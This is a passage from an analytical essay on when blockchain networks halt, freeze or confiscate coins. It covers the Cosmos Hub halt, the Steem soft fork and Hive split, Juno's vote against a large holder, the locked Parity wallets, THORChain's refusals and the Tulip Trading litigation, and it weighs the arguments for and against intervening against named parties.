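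When the chain stopped in November, people who kept their ATOM on an exchange could still sell it, but those who held their own keys could not move theirs. Coin Insider's *Cosmos Hub Halt Disrupts ATOM Transfers on Major Exchanges* explains that exchanges could still process trades between customers in their own books. Coinbase suspended ATOM deposits and withdrawals and allowed only limit orders, in which the customer sets the price. Kraken warned of delays to deposits and withdrawals but announced no such limits on trading.

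In September the Hub's users faced this disruption for more than a day so that validators could hold about $2.5 million, including the unfinished swap. These users had no part in Neutron's vote. Freezing the attacker's address would have spared them, but Bybit's survey had found no working way to freeze addresses on the Hub. Sui's validators could block two addresses while everyone else kept trading. Leaving out a blacklist protects a network's neutrality, but validators who decide to intervene may then have to halt the chain for everyone.

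Validators with slightly more than a third of the stake can stop the chain, even if the rest object. Restarting it requires two thirds of the stake, so a larger group has to accept the terms, including any transfer of coins. That group decides under pressure, though, because the chain stays down until its members agree.

A network that stops readily is also cheap for outsiders to disrupt. The Neutron attacker spent about $20,000 and caused a day's outage on a much larger chain. Someone who had bet that ATOM's price would fall might have been satisfied with the outage, even if the validators had recovered every coin. Such an attacker would only need to steal something on a neighbouring chain and send it across.

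The strongest argument for a halt is that it can improve a network's bargaining position as well as buy time for new software. On 6 September 2026 someone withdrew 3,998.5 BTC, worth about $320 million, from the Liquid Network, a chain linked to Bitcoin whose blocks come from a fixed group of companies. Liquid stopped, which closed the bridge to Bitcoin, and its developers asked exchanges to suspend the token. As White recounts, the people responsible had called themselves white hats in a message attached to the withdrawal. After negotiating, they returned 3,400 BTC and kept about 600, or 15 per cent. They may always have meant to return most of it, so it is hard to say how much the halt contributed. Liquid's users had to wait during the negotiations.

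## Leaving one party behind: Steem, Hive and confiscation by vote

A community that has lost control of its chain can still act against one party by copying the ledger without that party's balance and continuing as a separate network. The party keeps its coins on the old chain but gets none on the new one. The miners behind Ethereum Classic accepted a split to preserve every balance, whereas users of Steem, a social media blockchain, split off in March 2020 to exclude the balance of Justin Sun, the entrepreneur whose WLFI tokens an issuer later froze.

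### How Steem elects its operators

Steem uses delegated proof of stake, in which token holders elect the operators who produce blocks. Steem calls these operators witnesses. According to *SteemOps* (2021), a study of activity on the chain, the 20 witnesses with the most votes produce the blocks, along with one more whom the software picks at random. To vote, a user locks up STEEM, the chain's token, and can later withdraw it only in 13 equal weekly installments.

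Each user can vote for up to 30 witnesses, either directly or through a proxy. In an example from *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020), Alice and Bob each have $100 of stake and Alice makes Bob her proxy. Each witness Bob votes for then receives the full $200 of voting weight, not a share of it.

This makes it possible for a minority to win every seat. Suppose there are 100 tokens. One holder has 40 and votes for 20 candidates, and 60 other people have one token each:

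| How votes count | What the other 60 do | Large holder's seats |
|---|---|---|
| Each token backs one candidate | Put 5 tokens behind each of 12 candidates | 8 of 20 |
| Each token backs up to 30 candidates | All vote for the same 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Each token backs up to 30 candidates | Split evenly between two different lists | 20 of 20 |
| Each token backs up to 30 candidates | 35 vote for the same 20, and 25 don't vote | 20 of 20 |

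On Steem, a holder with 40 of 100 tokens could choose all 20 elected operators if the other holders did not vote or disagreed on candidates, because taking every seat requires only beating the most popular rival candidate. On a typical chain that requires two-thirds agreement, the same 40 tokens would give the holder only a veto.

*Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) found that Steem's group of witnesses changed slowly and suggested that a few large holders might already control the seats.

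### The freeze on Steemit's stake

Steemit Inc., the company behind the chain's main website, had mined a large amount of STEEM when the chain began. Users called this the "ninja-mined" stake because they thought the company had had an unfair advantage. In *Softfork 0.22.2 // The Steema Carta*, one witness listed promises Steemit had made over the years, including that it would not vote with the stake and would spend it on developing the chain and attracting new users. The software did not enforce these promises.

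Sun, who had founded a rival blockchain called Tron, bought the company in February 2020. He wanted to move the STEEM token to Tron, and held back 30 per cent of the price until that happened. The stake was about 65 million STEEM, roughly 18 per cent of the supply. Many users feared that he would vote with it.

The witnesses acted first. The *Wolf Witness Statement* (2020) records that most of them adopted a soft fork at 22:00 UTC on 23 February, blocking certain transactions from Steemit's accounts. Their joint announcement, the *Steem Consensus Witness Statement*, named five accounts and 12 forbidden operations, including voting, appointing a proxy, transferring tokens and withdrawing stake. They called the measure temporary and reversible but set no end date.

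They chose a soft fork partly because a hard fork would have taken longer, giving Steemit time to vote out the witnesses who supported it. They also gave no warning, because anyone warned of a freeze on their voting stake can use the votes to prevent it.

One commenter asked why the witnesses had blocked transfers as well as votes, since withdrawing the stake would take 13 weeks and leave time to prepare a response. A supporter answered that even one week's withdrawal, 5 million of the 65 million STEEM, would have a large effect. Steemit could have sent it to a new account, staked it again and voted with it. The supporter thought this would probably have made the new account one of the five largest stakeholders.

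Other users objected that Sun had paid for the stake and that nobody would invest in a chain where 20 operators could disable a stake someone had bought. The witnesses' defenders replied that the promises bound Steemit, which Sun had bought. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the stake out of elections, but a weaker one for stopping its owner from selling it.

### Votes from exchange deposits

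Sun could not vote with the frozen tokens, so he needed votes from other holders' tokens. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reported that the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex staked a combined total of more than 42 million STEEM on 2 March. Steemit's side used the account dev365 as a proxy and voted out all 20 elected witnesses. The replacements adopted a hard fork that released Steemit's stake. In a post defending the hard fork, Steemit called the soft fork malicious and possibly criminal.

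Steemit's 65 million STEEM and the exchanges' 42 million together made up about 30 per cent of all STEEM. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations governed by token vote, reports that Sun bought that share, which looks too high for his stake alone. It describes a struggle in which each side tried to install its own 20 witnesses and Sun eventually won.

The exchanges voted with tokens that customers had deposited. An exchange holds the keys to its customers' coins, so it can vote with them as if it owned them. The customers had not been asked about the election, but they bear any resulting fall in the price. The exchanges also took on a risk, because customers expect to withdraw at any time and the exchanges could now recover only about 3.2 million STEEM a week.

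### The launch of Hive

Sun's opponents could no longer control Steem, so they copied it to a new chain, Hive, which they launched at 14:00 UTC on 20 March 2020. A user with 10 STEEM and another 1,000 staked would have 10 HIVE and another 1,000 staked on Hive, and keep everything on Steem. The same keys worked on both chains.

*Announcing the Launch of Hive Blockchain* listed two groups that would receive nothing on Hive: the accounts that held the ninja-mined stake, and people who had "actively contributed to (and publicly declared support for)" the centralisation of Steem. Commenters repeatedly asked for a list of the second group. Steem's new witnesses later counted 326 excluded accounts with 83.2 million STEEM, about 23 per cent of the supply. If that total includes Steemit's 65 million, the other accounts held about 18 million.

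Hive's founders could point to Steemit's broken promise to justify excluding its stake, but they had no such reason to exclude Steemit's supporters, who had made no promise about their own tokens. Penalising people for public support also requires somebody to judge what they said.

The two sides disagreed about whether Hive had taken anything. Hive's defenders argued that HIVE did not exist before the split, so nobody could have lost any. The new Steem witnesses pointed to transfers on Hive's ledger, which showed that the software had copied the excluded balances and then moved them to a community fund. The excluded users had lost no STEEM, but they missed out on coins they could have sold. FXStreet's *Hive continues independence push as Steem stakeholders migrate to new chain* (2020) reported that HIVE was trading about 20 per cent above STEEM on some exchanges five days after the launch.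 At that premium, 1,000 coins on each chain were together worth 2.2 times as much as an excluded user's 1,000 STEEM.

Hive's developers also added a 30-day delay before newly staked tokens could count in elections. The delay would have prevented three exchanges from replacing every witness overnight, and a similar rule would have stopped the last-minute buyer in the Neutron vote. A patient buyer could still take over, but other holders would have a month to notice and vote.

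### Steem takes its opponents' tokens

Steem's new witnesses then acted against Hive's supporters. They first adopted a freeze, and on 20 May 2020 they carried out a hard fork that emptied 64 accounts. CoinDesk (2020) reported that they had announced the fork only two days earlier. In a letter, the affected users' lawyers put the amount taken at 23.6 million STEEM, then worth about $6.3 million.

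| | Soft fork, February | Hive split, March | Steem hard fork, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Steem's original witnesses | Hive's founders | Steem's new witnesses |
| Accounts | 5 | 326 | 64 |
| STEEM affected | about 65 million | 83.2 million | 23.6 million |
| What the owners lost | use of their STEEM | an equal amount of HIVE | their STEEM |

The new witnesses explained themselves in a post with the same main title as their predecessors', *Steem Consensus Witness Statement*. They accused the 64 of threatening the chain or helping to steal from STEEM holders, and Hive's side of sending malicious transactions, spamming users and draining the fund that pays authors. They also argued that they had behaved better than the old witnesses because they had announced their freeze in advance and reacted to things that had already happened.

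They had a point about notice, but their case for taking the tokens was weak. Hive's founders had taken no STEEM from anyone. As one commenter objected, the alleged offences varied in severity, but everyone on the list lost everything. Voters can remove an operator who runs disruptive software, and also taking the operator's savings does not make the chain safer.

The hard fork sent the tokens to a single account, community321. Soon afterwards an unknown party transferred them to the exchange Bittrex. CoinDesk's *Caught Up in Steem Squabble, Bittrex to Return Tokens Diverted* (2020) reported that Bittrex co-founder Richie Lai reluctantly agreed to send them back to a Steem wallet. Because the witnesses had put 64 people's balances in one account, anyone who could sign for it could move them all at once. Sui's shared recovery wallet was safer in this respect.

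The new witnesses also announced that they would cut the withdrawal period for staked tokens from 13 weeks to four to encourage more people to stake. But a shorter period also makes it easier for an exchange to lend its votes, because it gets its customers' tokens back sooner. Hive had moved in the opposite direction.

### Juno's votes against one holder

In 2022, Juno, a proof-of-stake network in the Cosmos family, took tokens from one holder through an on-chain vote, without splitting the chain. Shin (2022) wrote that this appeared to be the first time a blockchain community had successfully voted to change a single user's balance.

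When Juno launched in October 2021, it gave its token, JUNO, to people who had staked ATOM, at one JUNO per ATOM, up to 50,000 per address. One holder qualified at 52 addresses, and so could receive up to 2.6 million JUNO, and soon gathered the tokens at a single address. By March 2022 that address held 3.1 million JUNO, worth $105.9 million according to Stockhead's *In the history books Juno tokenholders set to seize funds of whale*.

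The community had already considered taking 90 per cent of the holder's JUNO. The holder told Juno's developers that it ran a fund for many clients and promised not to endanger the network. Voters then rejected the proposal, with only 7.1 per cent in favour, according to 30000feet's *Issue #60*.

In March, Core-1, Juno's founding developer team, tried again with Proposal 16, which would have left the holder 50,000 JUNO. Juno's *Correcting the gamed stakedrop* (2022) cites transfers into one account as evidence that one entity had controlled all 52 addresses. Core-1 considered it irrelevant whether the holder had meant to evade the cap.

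The transfers were good evidence of common control but not of cheating. *People vs. Juno Whale* (2022), by Polkachu, a company that ran a Juno validator, cited an analysis showing that the holder had typically put about 100,000 ATOM in each account before opening another. Someone who knew of the 50,000 cap would have used twice as many accounts, because half of each balance earned nothing. Polkachu concluded that the holder had been lucky, but still voted yes at first because the holder had kept the JUNO without telling the clients whose ATOM had earned it.

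Core-1 also warned that the holder had half of the quorum, the minimum turnout for a valid vote. That seems exaggerated, since turnout at a vote the following month implies a quorum of about 10.8 million JUNO, and the holder had 3.1 million, less than a third of that. The warning about the market was more serious, because the holder had more JUNO than the main trading pools could absorb. The holder answered that it had sold slowly and offered to keep its JUNO staked permanently.

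It also complained that Core-1 controlled or had delegated about 4.1 million of the votes in favour, and that validators who depended on those delegations would be afraid to vote no. Late in the vote it published private messages with one of Core-1's members. Core-1 then asked people to reject its own proposal, and Polkachu changed its vote, as it explained in *Change Vote to "No With Veto" on Juno Prop 16* (2022). Two days before voting ended, the yes side had led by 15 million votes to 3.2 million. The proposal still passed, by 11.6 million to 9.6 million.

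Proposal 16 signalled what voters wanted but moved no tokens. By April its supporters were instead arguing that the original distribution excluded exchanges and that the holder's business, CCN, had described itself as a crypto exchange service. In *Dear Juno Community*, CCN replied that it was closer to a custodian, which looks after clients' coins, and that the published rules did not exclude custodians. It also said that someone had changed the wording of the cap from "per address" to "per person and entity" when Proposal 16 came out.

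If the tokens belonged to clients, Juno could have paid them directly. CCN asked for an independent auditor to verify who the clients were and how much each should get. Voters rejected this, with 73 per cent against and another 11 per cent voting to veto it (*Confirmation by CCN to agree to Unity Prop*, Juno, 2022). They then approved Juno's *Unity Proposal* (2022) with 71 per cent in favour. It moved the whole balance to a contract under community control, without leaving the 50,000 that Proposal 16 would have allowed. A further vote was to decide what to do with the tokens.

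The software made the transfer on 4 May, but to the wrong address. Andrea Di Michele, one of the founding developers, had sent the programmers the contract's address with an unlabelled transaction hash underneath. According to Nairametrics' *Typo moves 36 million in seized Juno tokens to wrong wallet* (2022), they copied the hash instead, and about 3 million JUNO went to an address that nobody had a key to. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Juno accidentally transfers $36 million in seized funds to inaccessible wallet address* quoted Daniel Hwang, who helped run a validator, as saying that validators should have checked the code themselves.

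An ordinary user who made this mistake would have lost the coins for good, but Juno's voters approved a second upgrade, with 97 per cent in favour, to move them to the right contract. Juno's *Vertias Proposal Upgrade* (2022) called the wrong destination a "placeholder address" and assured voters that the funds were not at risk, which was true only because voters were willing to move coins without a signature again.

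### Who can exclude whom

Juno and Steem took tokens on the chain where the owners held them, which a split can't do. When Hive split off, Sun kept every STEEM he had bought, along with the original chain's name and its witnesses. Hive left out the balances of excluded accounts, but anyone may join the network, so those accounts could still take part and their owners could buy HIVE and vote with it.

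Hive's founders knew where Steemit's stake was, and the 13-week withdrawal period made that stake difficult to hide. Unstaked coins would be harder to exclude because their owner could move them to new addresses before the fork, as they could before a ledger edit.

The people who draw up the list also gain from it. After Hive moved 23 per cent of the coins to a fund, a person with 10 per cent of the original supply held 13 per cent of the remaining coins. The incentive was similar on Juno, where the holder pointed out that other JUNO owners would benefit if 3 million tokens could no longer be sold.

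CoinDesk (2022) contrasted Juno's vote with a fork, whose supporters have to persuade miners to follow them. An on-chain vote is clearer, but people can buy or borrow the votes. Hive's founders had to convince users, developers and exchanges that the new chain was worth using, while Sun needed the support of three exchanges to take over the old one. The holder targeted by Juno's Proposal 16 had about a tenth of the staked tokens and abstained. A party with a larger stake, or with an exchange's support, could defeat such a proposal and then use the same procedure against its proposers.

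## Should a network act against a named party?

Juno's voters and Steem's witnesses showed that a network can take one party's coins. People who debate whether it should mostly rely on two arguments, one for never intervening and one for intervening occasionally.

### The argument for never intervening

1. People rely on a blockchain because its rules bind everyone alike.

Supporters of the unforked Ethereum chain made the case against intervening in Ethereum Classic's declaration of independence (2016), a little over three weeks after the DAO fork. Their principle was "code is law", which for them meant that nobody may reverse a transaction for any reason. They admitted that rescuing The DAO's investors had "felt right" at first glance. But they argued that people around the world disagree about right and wrong, so nobody can rely on a ledger that depends on moral judgements. They also thought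 the fork had damaged fungibility, because the attacker's ether was no longer as good as anyone else's. In *Why Ethereum Classic Endures*, Burns (2025) still calls "code is law" "a moral commitment to the permanence of truth".

The declaration allows forks that fix faults in the protocol but forbids reversing transactions. In 2010, Bitcoin's developers had to do both after an overflow bug produced 184 billion forged bitcoins. Under a strict reading, they could have fixed the bug but would have had to leave the forged coins in circulation. So even committed supporters of the principle need someone to decide when the code is wrong.

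In *Credible Neutrality* (2020), Vitalik Buterin, who had helped carry out the DAO fork, says that a mechanism that pays 2 ether to whoever mines a block is credibly neutral because it visibly favours nobody in particular. A mechanism that pays Bob 1,000 coins because he has written a lot of code is not credibly neutral, even if Bob deserves them. Buterin adds that people must also be able to see that others consider the mechanism fair, because they want to know that those others won't abandon it the next day.

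Buterin gives four rules for designing such a mechanism:

- Don't write specific people or outcomes into it.
- Make the code public and let anyone verify that it runs correctly.
- Keep it simple.
- Don't change it too often.

An address freeze breaks the first rule. An emergency freeze also strains the last, because the people making the change know whom it will hurt.

But Buterin rejects "neutrality maximalism", the view that if something can't be done with complete neutrality, it shouldn't be done at all. He argues that a mechanism also has to solve problems people care about, and that an imperfect one may be acceptable for a while, preferably with a time limit or on a layer-2 network that users can leave. His examples are about matters such as paying developers, and he does not discuss freezes. Applied to freezes, his reasoning implies that naming an address is a serious drawback, but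 one a community could decide to accept.

2. An exception for one party invites the next.

Ethereum's users faced this question less than two years after the DAO fork. Parity Technologies, a company whose founders included Ethereum co-founder Gavin Wood, had written a wallet that several people could control together. Each wallet held its own ether and its own list of owners, but ran code from a shared program, called a library, at a fixed address. The library could also have an owner, but Parity had not assigned one.

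On 6 November 2017 a user known as devops199 ran the set-up function of Parity's wallet library, which made devops199 its owner, and then deleted the library. The wallets still held their ether, but nobody could move it because the code they relied on was gone. Parity counted 587 affected wallets holding 513,774.16 ether, according to its report, quoted by Sophos. That was about a seventh of the ether stolen from The DAO, but it was worth $162 million, roughly three times as much. A researcher told Fortune (2017) that only a hard fork could reactivate the library.

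A technical objection to Parity's first proposals was that people could no longer rely on a contract to do what it did when they read it. As Hacking Distributed (2017) explained, a contract's code on Ethereum could disappear but could not turn into different code. EIP-867, a more general proposal for a standard process to recover lost funds, also met strong opposition.

In April 2018 a narrower proposal, *EIP-999*, would only have placed a repaired copy of the library at the old address. It was less intrusive than the DAO fork because it would not have changed any balances. Its failure to win adoption suggests that the DAO fork had not made exceptions easy to obtain.

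Opponents repeatedly raised the issue of precedent, and one wrote, "EIPs like this are sort of like court cases: they set precedent." Others asked why Parity's users should get their money back when many other people had lost ether through their own mistakes. They also worried about bribery, because anyone with a fortune locked up would have good reason to pay for support. By then the locked ether was worth $264 million, according to CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune*.

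The proposal lost a vote of ether holders. Crowdfund Insider's *Gavin Wood Says Parity Will Not Fork Ethereum to Restore Frozen Funds* reported 639 voters, too few to show what holders in general wanted. Parity then promised not to split the chain, and the ether is still locked.

The defeat does not show that most people opposed every kind of recovery. One participant in the debate pointed out that some people would accept only a general process, while others would accept only a single exception. Suppose opinion had divided like this:

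| What people would accept | Share | EIP-867 (general process) | EIP-999 (one exception) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | no | no |
| Only a general process | 20% | yes | no |
| Only a single exception | 20% | no | yes |
| Either | 20% | yes | yes |
| Total in favour | | 40% | 40% |

In this example 60 per cent would accept some form of recovery, but both proposals fail.

The DAO fork led people to ask for further exceptions, and they still do. The latest request, *EIP-XXXX* (the number is a placeholder), dates from after November 2025. Ethereum's users have granted none of these requests, partly because they feared setting a precedent, so Parity does not show that the fear is unnecessary.

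Repeat interventions have been easier where fewer people must agree. Arbitrum's council seized coins in April 2026 and again six months later, each time using only its members' signatures. Supporters of a fork on Ethereum have to persuade developers, operators and exchanges each time, which gives opponents a new chance to stop it.

3. Each exception teaches courts and police that they can order another.

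A court can order an intervention even if the network has never made one before, as the English High Court did with its order to the company behind Oasis. But an earlier intervention shows publicly that the network can act, and it can put the coins within a court's reach, as Arbitrum's first seizure did.

A network that refuses to make exceptions still receives requests for them. In September 2026 the exchange Bitget asked the swapping network THORChain to refuse service to the addresses of a thief who had taken more than $380 million, and THORChain declined. Weeks later, after the Binance theft, the FBI urged THORChain's node operators, among many other services, to block the stolen funds. The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026) reported that the FBI had published 608 Ethereum addresses, 19 Bitcoin addresses and one Solana address. The list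 included no Tron addresses, although the thieves were moving hundreds of millions of dollars there.

The authorities can also freeze large sums by working with companies. TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers* quotes the US Department of Justice as saying that government and private efforts had frozen more than $2.7 billion of the Binance money. The department had worked with "virtual asset service providers" (exchanges and similar businesses) and already had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion.

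4. Developers who expect a rescue take less care.

One opponent of EIP-999 argued that a bailout would lead developers to think they could ignore good practice. Parity had been careless. It released the faulty wallet code on 20 July 2017, a year after the DAO fork. Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* reports that a GitHub user pointed out the problem in early August and recommended running the set-up function, which would have prevented the loss. Parity treated the recommendation as an improvement for a later update.

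Nothing in this record shows that Parity was counting on a rescue, and there is little other evidence for the premise. A proper test would compare similar applications on networks that rescue users and networks that don't. This would be difficult because developers often run the same application on several networks. Balancer's programmers, for example, could not have expected every network hosting their exchange to do what Gnosis Chain did. A rescue also does little for a developer's reputation.

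The premise may apply better to users, who might put money into risky applications if they expect to recover any losses. Parity's customers had even less reason than its programmers to expect a fork, but they bore most of the loss.

Therefore, a network should never act against a named party.

The conclusion that a network should never act against a named party goes further than the premises, which describe harms that might sometimes be justified. It also requires believing that people deciding under pressure will make so many mistakes that a complete ban would do less harm. Juno gives some support to that view. Its voters took a holder's tokens even though the evidence of cheating was weak and the justification had changed.

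### THORChain's refusals

THORChain's representatives defended its refusal to block the stolen Bitget funds by calling the network "decentralized and permissionless". They compared it to Bitcoin, Ethereum and BNB Chain, and asked whether anyone would expect those networks to halt when stolen money passed through. Protos' *THORChain refuses to block Bitget funds, despite pausing after own hack* pointed out that BNB Chain was a poor example, because its validators had halted it in 2022 to trap a thief.

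Critics called the refusal hypocritical because THORChain's operators had stopped trading in May after a thief took about $10 million from THORChain itself. The network's defence was that the May halt protected the protocol and did not single out the thief's addresses. That distinction is real, and Ethereum Classic's declaration relies on a similar one. But it means the operators will stop everyone's trading over their own losses, though not over a much larger loss elsewhere.

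They also earn money from the traffic. THORChain processed $678 million in the two days after the Bitget theft and took in almost $1.2 million. In the previous week it had processed $20 million to $60 million a day. This income is a reason not to treat their refusal as a stand on principle that costs them money, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

After the FBI's alert about the Binance theft, THORChain's technical co-founder, Chad Barraford, said investigators could already see everything the node operators could. He did not say whether the operators would block the listed addresses. By then THORChain was already in an emergency pause for an unrelated reason. A reorg on Ethereum had caused it to refund a deposit of 10 ether twice, an error worth perhaps $20,000. The pause shut out all users, including the thieves, and the next day trading was still suspended on 10 of the 13 chains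 THORChain connects.

### The argument for intervening

1. People maintain the rules and can always change them.

The forks on Ethereum and Gnosis Chain leave little doubt that a network can act against a named party. Philippe Schommers of Gnosis relied on this when he asked his community to discuss how to use a power it still had.

But a supporter of Ethereum Classic can agree that operators can change balances and still ask them to promise not to. Such a promise is useful because they could break it. The premise therefore refutes the claim that a blockchain cannot be changed, but it doesn't show that changing one is acceptable.

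2. Refusing to act is also a choice, and it has victims.

Defenders of the DAO fork could point to thousands of investors who stood to lose much of their money. The case for unlocking the Parity wallets is harder to dismiss as a bailout of careless programmers, because most of the wallets' owners had not written the library and could not have repaired it. The locked coins would be worth about $1.2 billion at the April 2026 price of ether.

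*EIP-XXXX* asks for "a deliberate yes, or a deliberate no", arguing that postponing a decision can amount to refusing. Ethereum's developers have discussed removing long-dormant accounts from the data every node must keep, and the locked wallets have been inactive since 2017. If the wallets are removed before a decision is made, the owners could lose their claim without anyone having voted against it.

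After a theft, even a short delay can give the thief time to move the funds out of reach. If the members of Arbitrum's council had waited for complete agreement, the funds might have been gone before they acted.

An operator who freezes the wrong address causes a loss, while one who refuses to help leaves in place a loss that somebody else caused, so most people would want stronger evidence before freezing an address. The victims of a theft are also easier to see than the people a future blocklist might harm by mistake, which can make intervention look better than it is. THORChain's operators are less like bystanders, because they carry out the thieves' swaps for a fee.

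3. A narrow act, with its reasons made public, does not destroy the rule.

Ethereum is the best evidence that a network can intervene once and still keep a strong norm against doing so. The DAO fork caused a lasting split, but people there still treat interference with balances as almost forbidden. Users later refused to rescue Parity's customers, and developers rejected a rollback after the Bybit theft. The Ethereum Foundation lists censorship resistance among the properties of Ethereum that "cannot be displaced", and the planned FOCIL change would make it harder for block producers to exclude anyone. The seizures on Gnosis Chain and Arbitrum are too recent to show whether those networks will keep a similar norm.

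Targeting an action narrowly protects bystanders, but it does not make the decision about the target correct. Juno's vote affected a single address and was still badly argued. Publishing the reasons helps only if people can check them and apply them to the next case. Critics of the Gnosis Chain fork wanted such reasons when they asked why earlier victims had received nothing.

*EIP-XXXX* tries to meet this objection by proposing a general rule instead of naming Parity's library. A destroyed library would have to meet six conditions, including that a stranger destroyed it through a security flaw and that the wallets depending on it still hold ether. There would be two ways to show that the wallets' owners agreed:

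| | First route | Second route |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who must respond | no separate minimum | those with at least 30% of the affected ether |
| Consent needed | at least 50% of all affected ether | at least 83% of the ether whose owners responded |
| Opposition allowed | under 10% | under 10% of the ether whose owners responded |

Under the second route, owners of about 25 per cent of the affected ether (83 per cent of 30 per cent) could be enough. All of them would benefit from the recovery. Other ether holders would have a say only when the community decided whether to adopt the rule.

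The rule is also less general than it looks. Its supporters note that an earlier change to Ethereum prevents libraries from being destroyed this way again. Every library that could qualify had therefore been lost before anyone wrote the conditions, and everyone knew who would benefit most. Buterin's reason for keeping rule changes infrequent applies here, because people who already know the winners can write a rule to suit them without naming anyone. A better test of neutrality would be a rule adopted before anyone knew whose coins it would affect.

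One reply predicted that developers would ignore the proposal because it would set a precedent.

Therefore, a network may sometimes act against a named party.

The conclusion that a network may sometimes act against a named party is better supported by its premises than the conclusion that it never should. Those premises do not show that a network has to act, or that any particular group should have the keys to do so.

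### Whether operators have a legal duty to act

Tulip Trading, a Seychelles company controlled by the computer scientist Craig Wright, claimed that hackers had erased its private key and cut it off from bitcoin worth billions of pounds, according to the law firm Ashurst. It asked the English courts to find that Bitcoin's developers had a duty to write a patch that would give it back control of the coins. It sought compensation if they did not (Markezic and Bacina, 2022).

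Tulip relied partly on fiduciary duty, an obligation, such as a trustee's, to act loyally in another person's interest. The High Court rejected the claim at an early stage in March 2022, when deciding whether Tulip could sue developers who were abroad. One reason, according to Taylor Wessing (2022), was that the developers were a changing group of contributors without any organisation.

On 3 February 2023 the Court of Appeal allowed Tulip Trading's case against 16 developers to go to trial. Lord Justice Birss saw a "realistic argument" that the developers were fiduciaries. Rosling King's *Tulip Trading Ltd v Van Der Laan & Others* (2023) quotes him as saying that their duties might include introducing code to move an owner's bitcoin to safety. He added that this would require a significant development of the law. Lubbock (2023) stresses in *Tulip* that the court decided only that the claim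 was arguable.

The Barrister Group's *The Tulip Trading case and the future of liability in Web3* explains that the court treated decentralisation as a fact to be examined at trial. If a few developers controlled the network, the law might have given them duties to match. But Tulip dropped its claim before trial in April 2024, after the High Court had found in another case that Wright was not Satoshi Nakamoto. Law360's *Craig Wright's Tulip Trading discontinues High Court of England and Wales claim* (2024) reported that Tulip faced costs on the indemnity basis, under which the winning side can usually recover more of its legal bill.

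The Tulip case shows why a duty to rescue would be hard to apply. Tulip never proved at trial that it owned the coins, so developers who obeyed its demand might have given billions of pounds to the wrong person. A duty of loyalty would also be awkward when two people claim the same coins, since a patch that helps one harms the other. Even if Tulip had won, the developers could not have made miners and other node operators install the patch.

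No BS Bitcoin's *Craig Wright Discontinues Tulip Trading Case in Major Win for Bitcoin Developers* reported that the Bitcoin Legal Defense Fund, which supports developers in such cases, welcomed the outcome because lawsuits can drive volunteers away from the network. The fund has an obvious interest, but its concern is reasonable, because unpaid contributors are unlikely to keep writing code if doing so could expose them to a claim for billions.

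Tulip sued developers, so the courts did not decide what validators owe to coin owners. A validator on a large network usually cannot freeze an address alone, so it is hard to hold it responsible for a thief's escape. A security council such as Arbitrum's is more exposed to liability because it is a known, organised group that can move coins without asking anybody to install software. The High Court's point about a changing group of contributors would give its members little protection.

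The ability to freeze coins therefore makes an operator a plausible target for a court order, as happened to the company behind Oasis. English courts have not settled whether it also creates a duty to act before a court orders anything. Operators could avoid the question by giving up the ability, but on a network like Arbitrum they would lose the emergency keys that also let them fix a serious bug quickly.

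## When networks acted and when they refused

Ethereum's users changed balances to rescue The DAO's investors in 2016, but two years later they would not unlock the Parity wallets. A community's general view of intervention therefore does not determine what it will do in a particular case. The decision may depend more on whether the chain's own software was at fault, whether the holder could still move the coins, how many people had to agree, and how large the loss was for the network.

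### Elem and Talmon's grid

Elem and Talmon classify emergency measures by five levels of scope and three kinds of authority. The table gives one of their examples for each combination. Aave, Beanstalk, Compound, MakerDAO and Yearn are financial applications that run on blockchains, and Poly Network is a bridge.

| What the measure affects | Key holders decide | A delegated body decides | A vote or broad agreement decides |
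|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network | BNB Chain's halt, 2022 | Poly Network's response to a $611 million theft, 2021 | Ethereum's DAO fork, 2016 |
| One token | Tether's freezes | A stop on withdrawals by Gnosis's bridge board, 2025 | Yearn's destruction of stolen tokens, 2025 |
| One application | Beanstalk's shutdown, 2022 | Pauses by Aave's guardians | MakerDAO's emergency shutdown, since removed |
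| One feature | Compound's price-feed pauses, 2021 | Aave's pauses of single markets | MakerDAO's limits on USDC trades, 2023 |
| One account | Sonic's account freeze, 2025 | Flow's recovery, 2025 | Sui's transfer of the Cetus money, 2025 |

Some placements are debatable. BNB Chain's halt counts as a decision by key holders, although the developers had to contact the validators one by one. VeChain has objected to Bybit's description of its blacklist as a hidden power, because VeChain's validators were enforcing a list the community had voted for.

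The grid covers any emergency measure, including a company's pause of its own application. Elem and Talmon started with 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and excluded ten economic collapses, such as the failure of the exchange FTX, and 94 other cases, such as phishing, in which no emergency measure would have worked. That left 601 technical exploits with total losses of $9.6 billion. Someone used an emergency measure in 130 of them, and the detailed analysis uses 52 cases with verified timing and outcomes.

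The 130 cases make up 22 per cent of the 601 but 78 per cent of the losses. The average loss was about $58 million where someone intervened and $4 million where nobody did. People may be more willing to intervene when more money is at stake, or researchers may be more likely to hear about interventions in large thefts.

### How fast and how well the measures worked

| Who decided | Cases | Typical time to contain the theft | Average share of the loss contained |
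|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| A delegated body | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A vote or broad agreement | 5 | days to weeks | 87.8% |

Response time runs from the first credible alert, so it excludes any period before anyone noticed the theft. After the 2022 Ronin bridge theft, that period lasted six days.

Votes have the best figure in the last column, at 87.8 per cent. It covers five cases: the DAO fork, the Gnosis Chain fork, Sui's vote, VeChain's blacklist and a MakerDAO vote. It excludes failed proposals, such as the one to unlock the Parity wallets. On Gnosis Chain and Sui, validators had frozen the money before anyone decided where it should go, and on Ethereum The DAO's waiting periods had held it in place. The figure therefore measures what a community can recover once something else has stopped the money from moving. Elem and Talmon themselves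 warn that these cases are few and mixed.

They also conclude that faster measures save more money. The averages in the table do not support this, since the fastest group saved the smallest share of the money. Key holders may face harder cases, such as thefts that are over before anyone raises the alarm.

The Balancer theft of November 2025 is better evidence that the ability to act matters. Balancer's programmers had given its pools an emergency pause that expired after a fixed time. The attacker succeeded against one version of the pools, where the pause had expired, but the team contained the loss in a newer version by using the pause, which still worked there. Because the attack and the team were the same in both, this comparison avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between networks.

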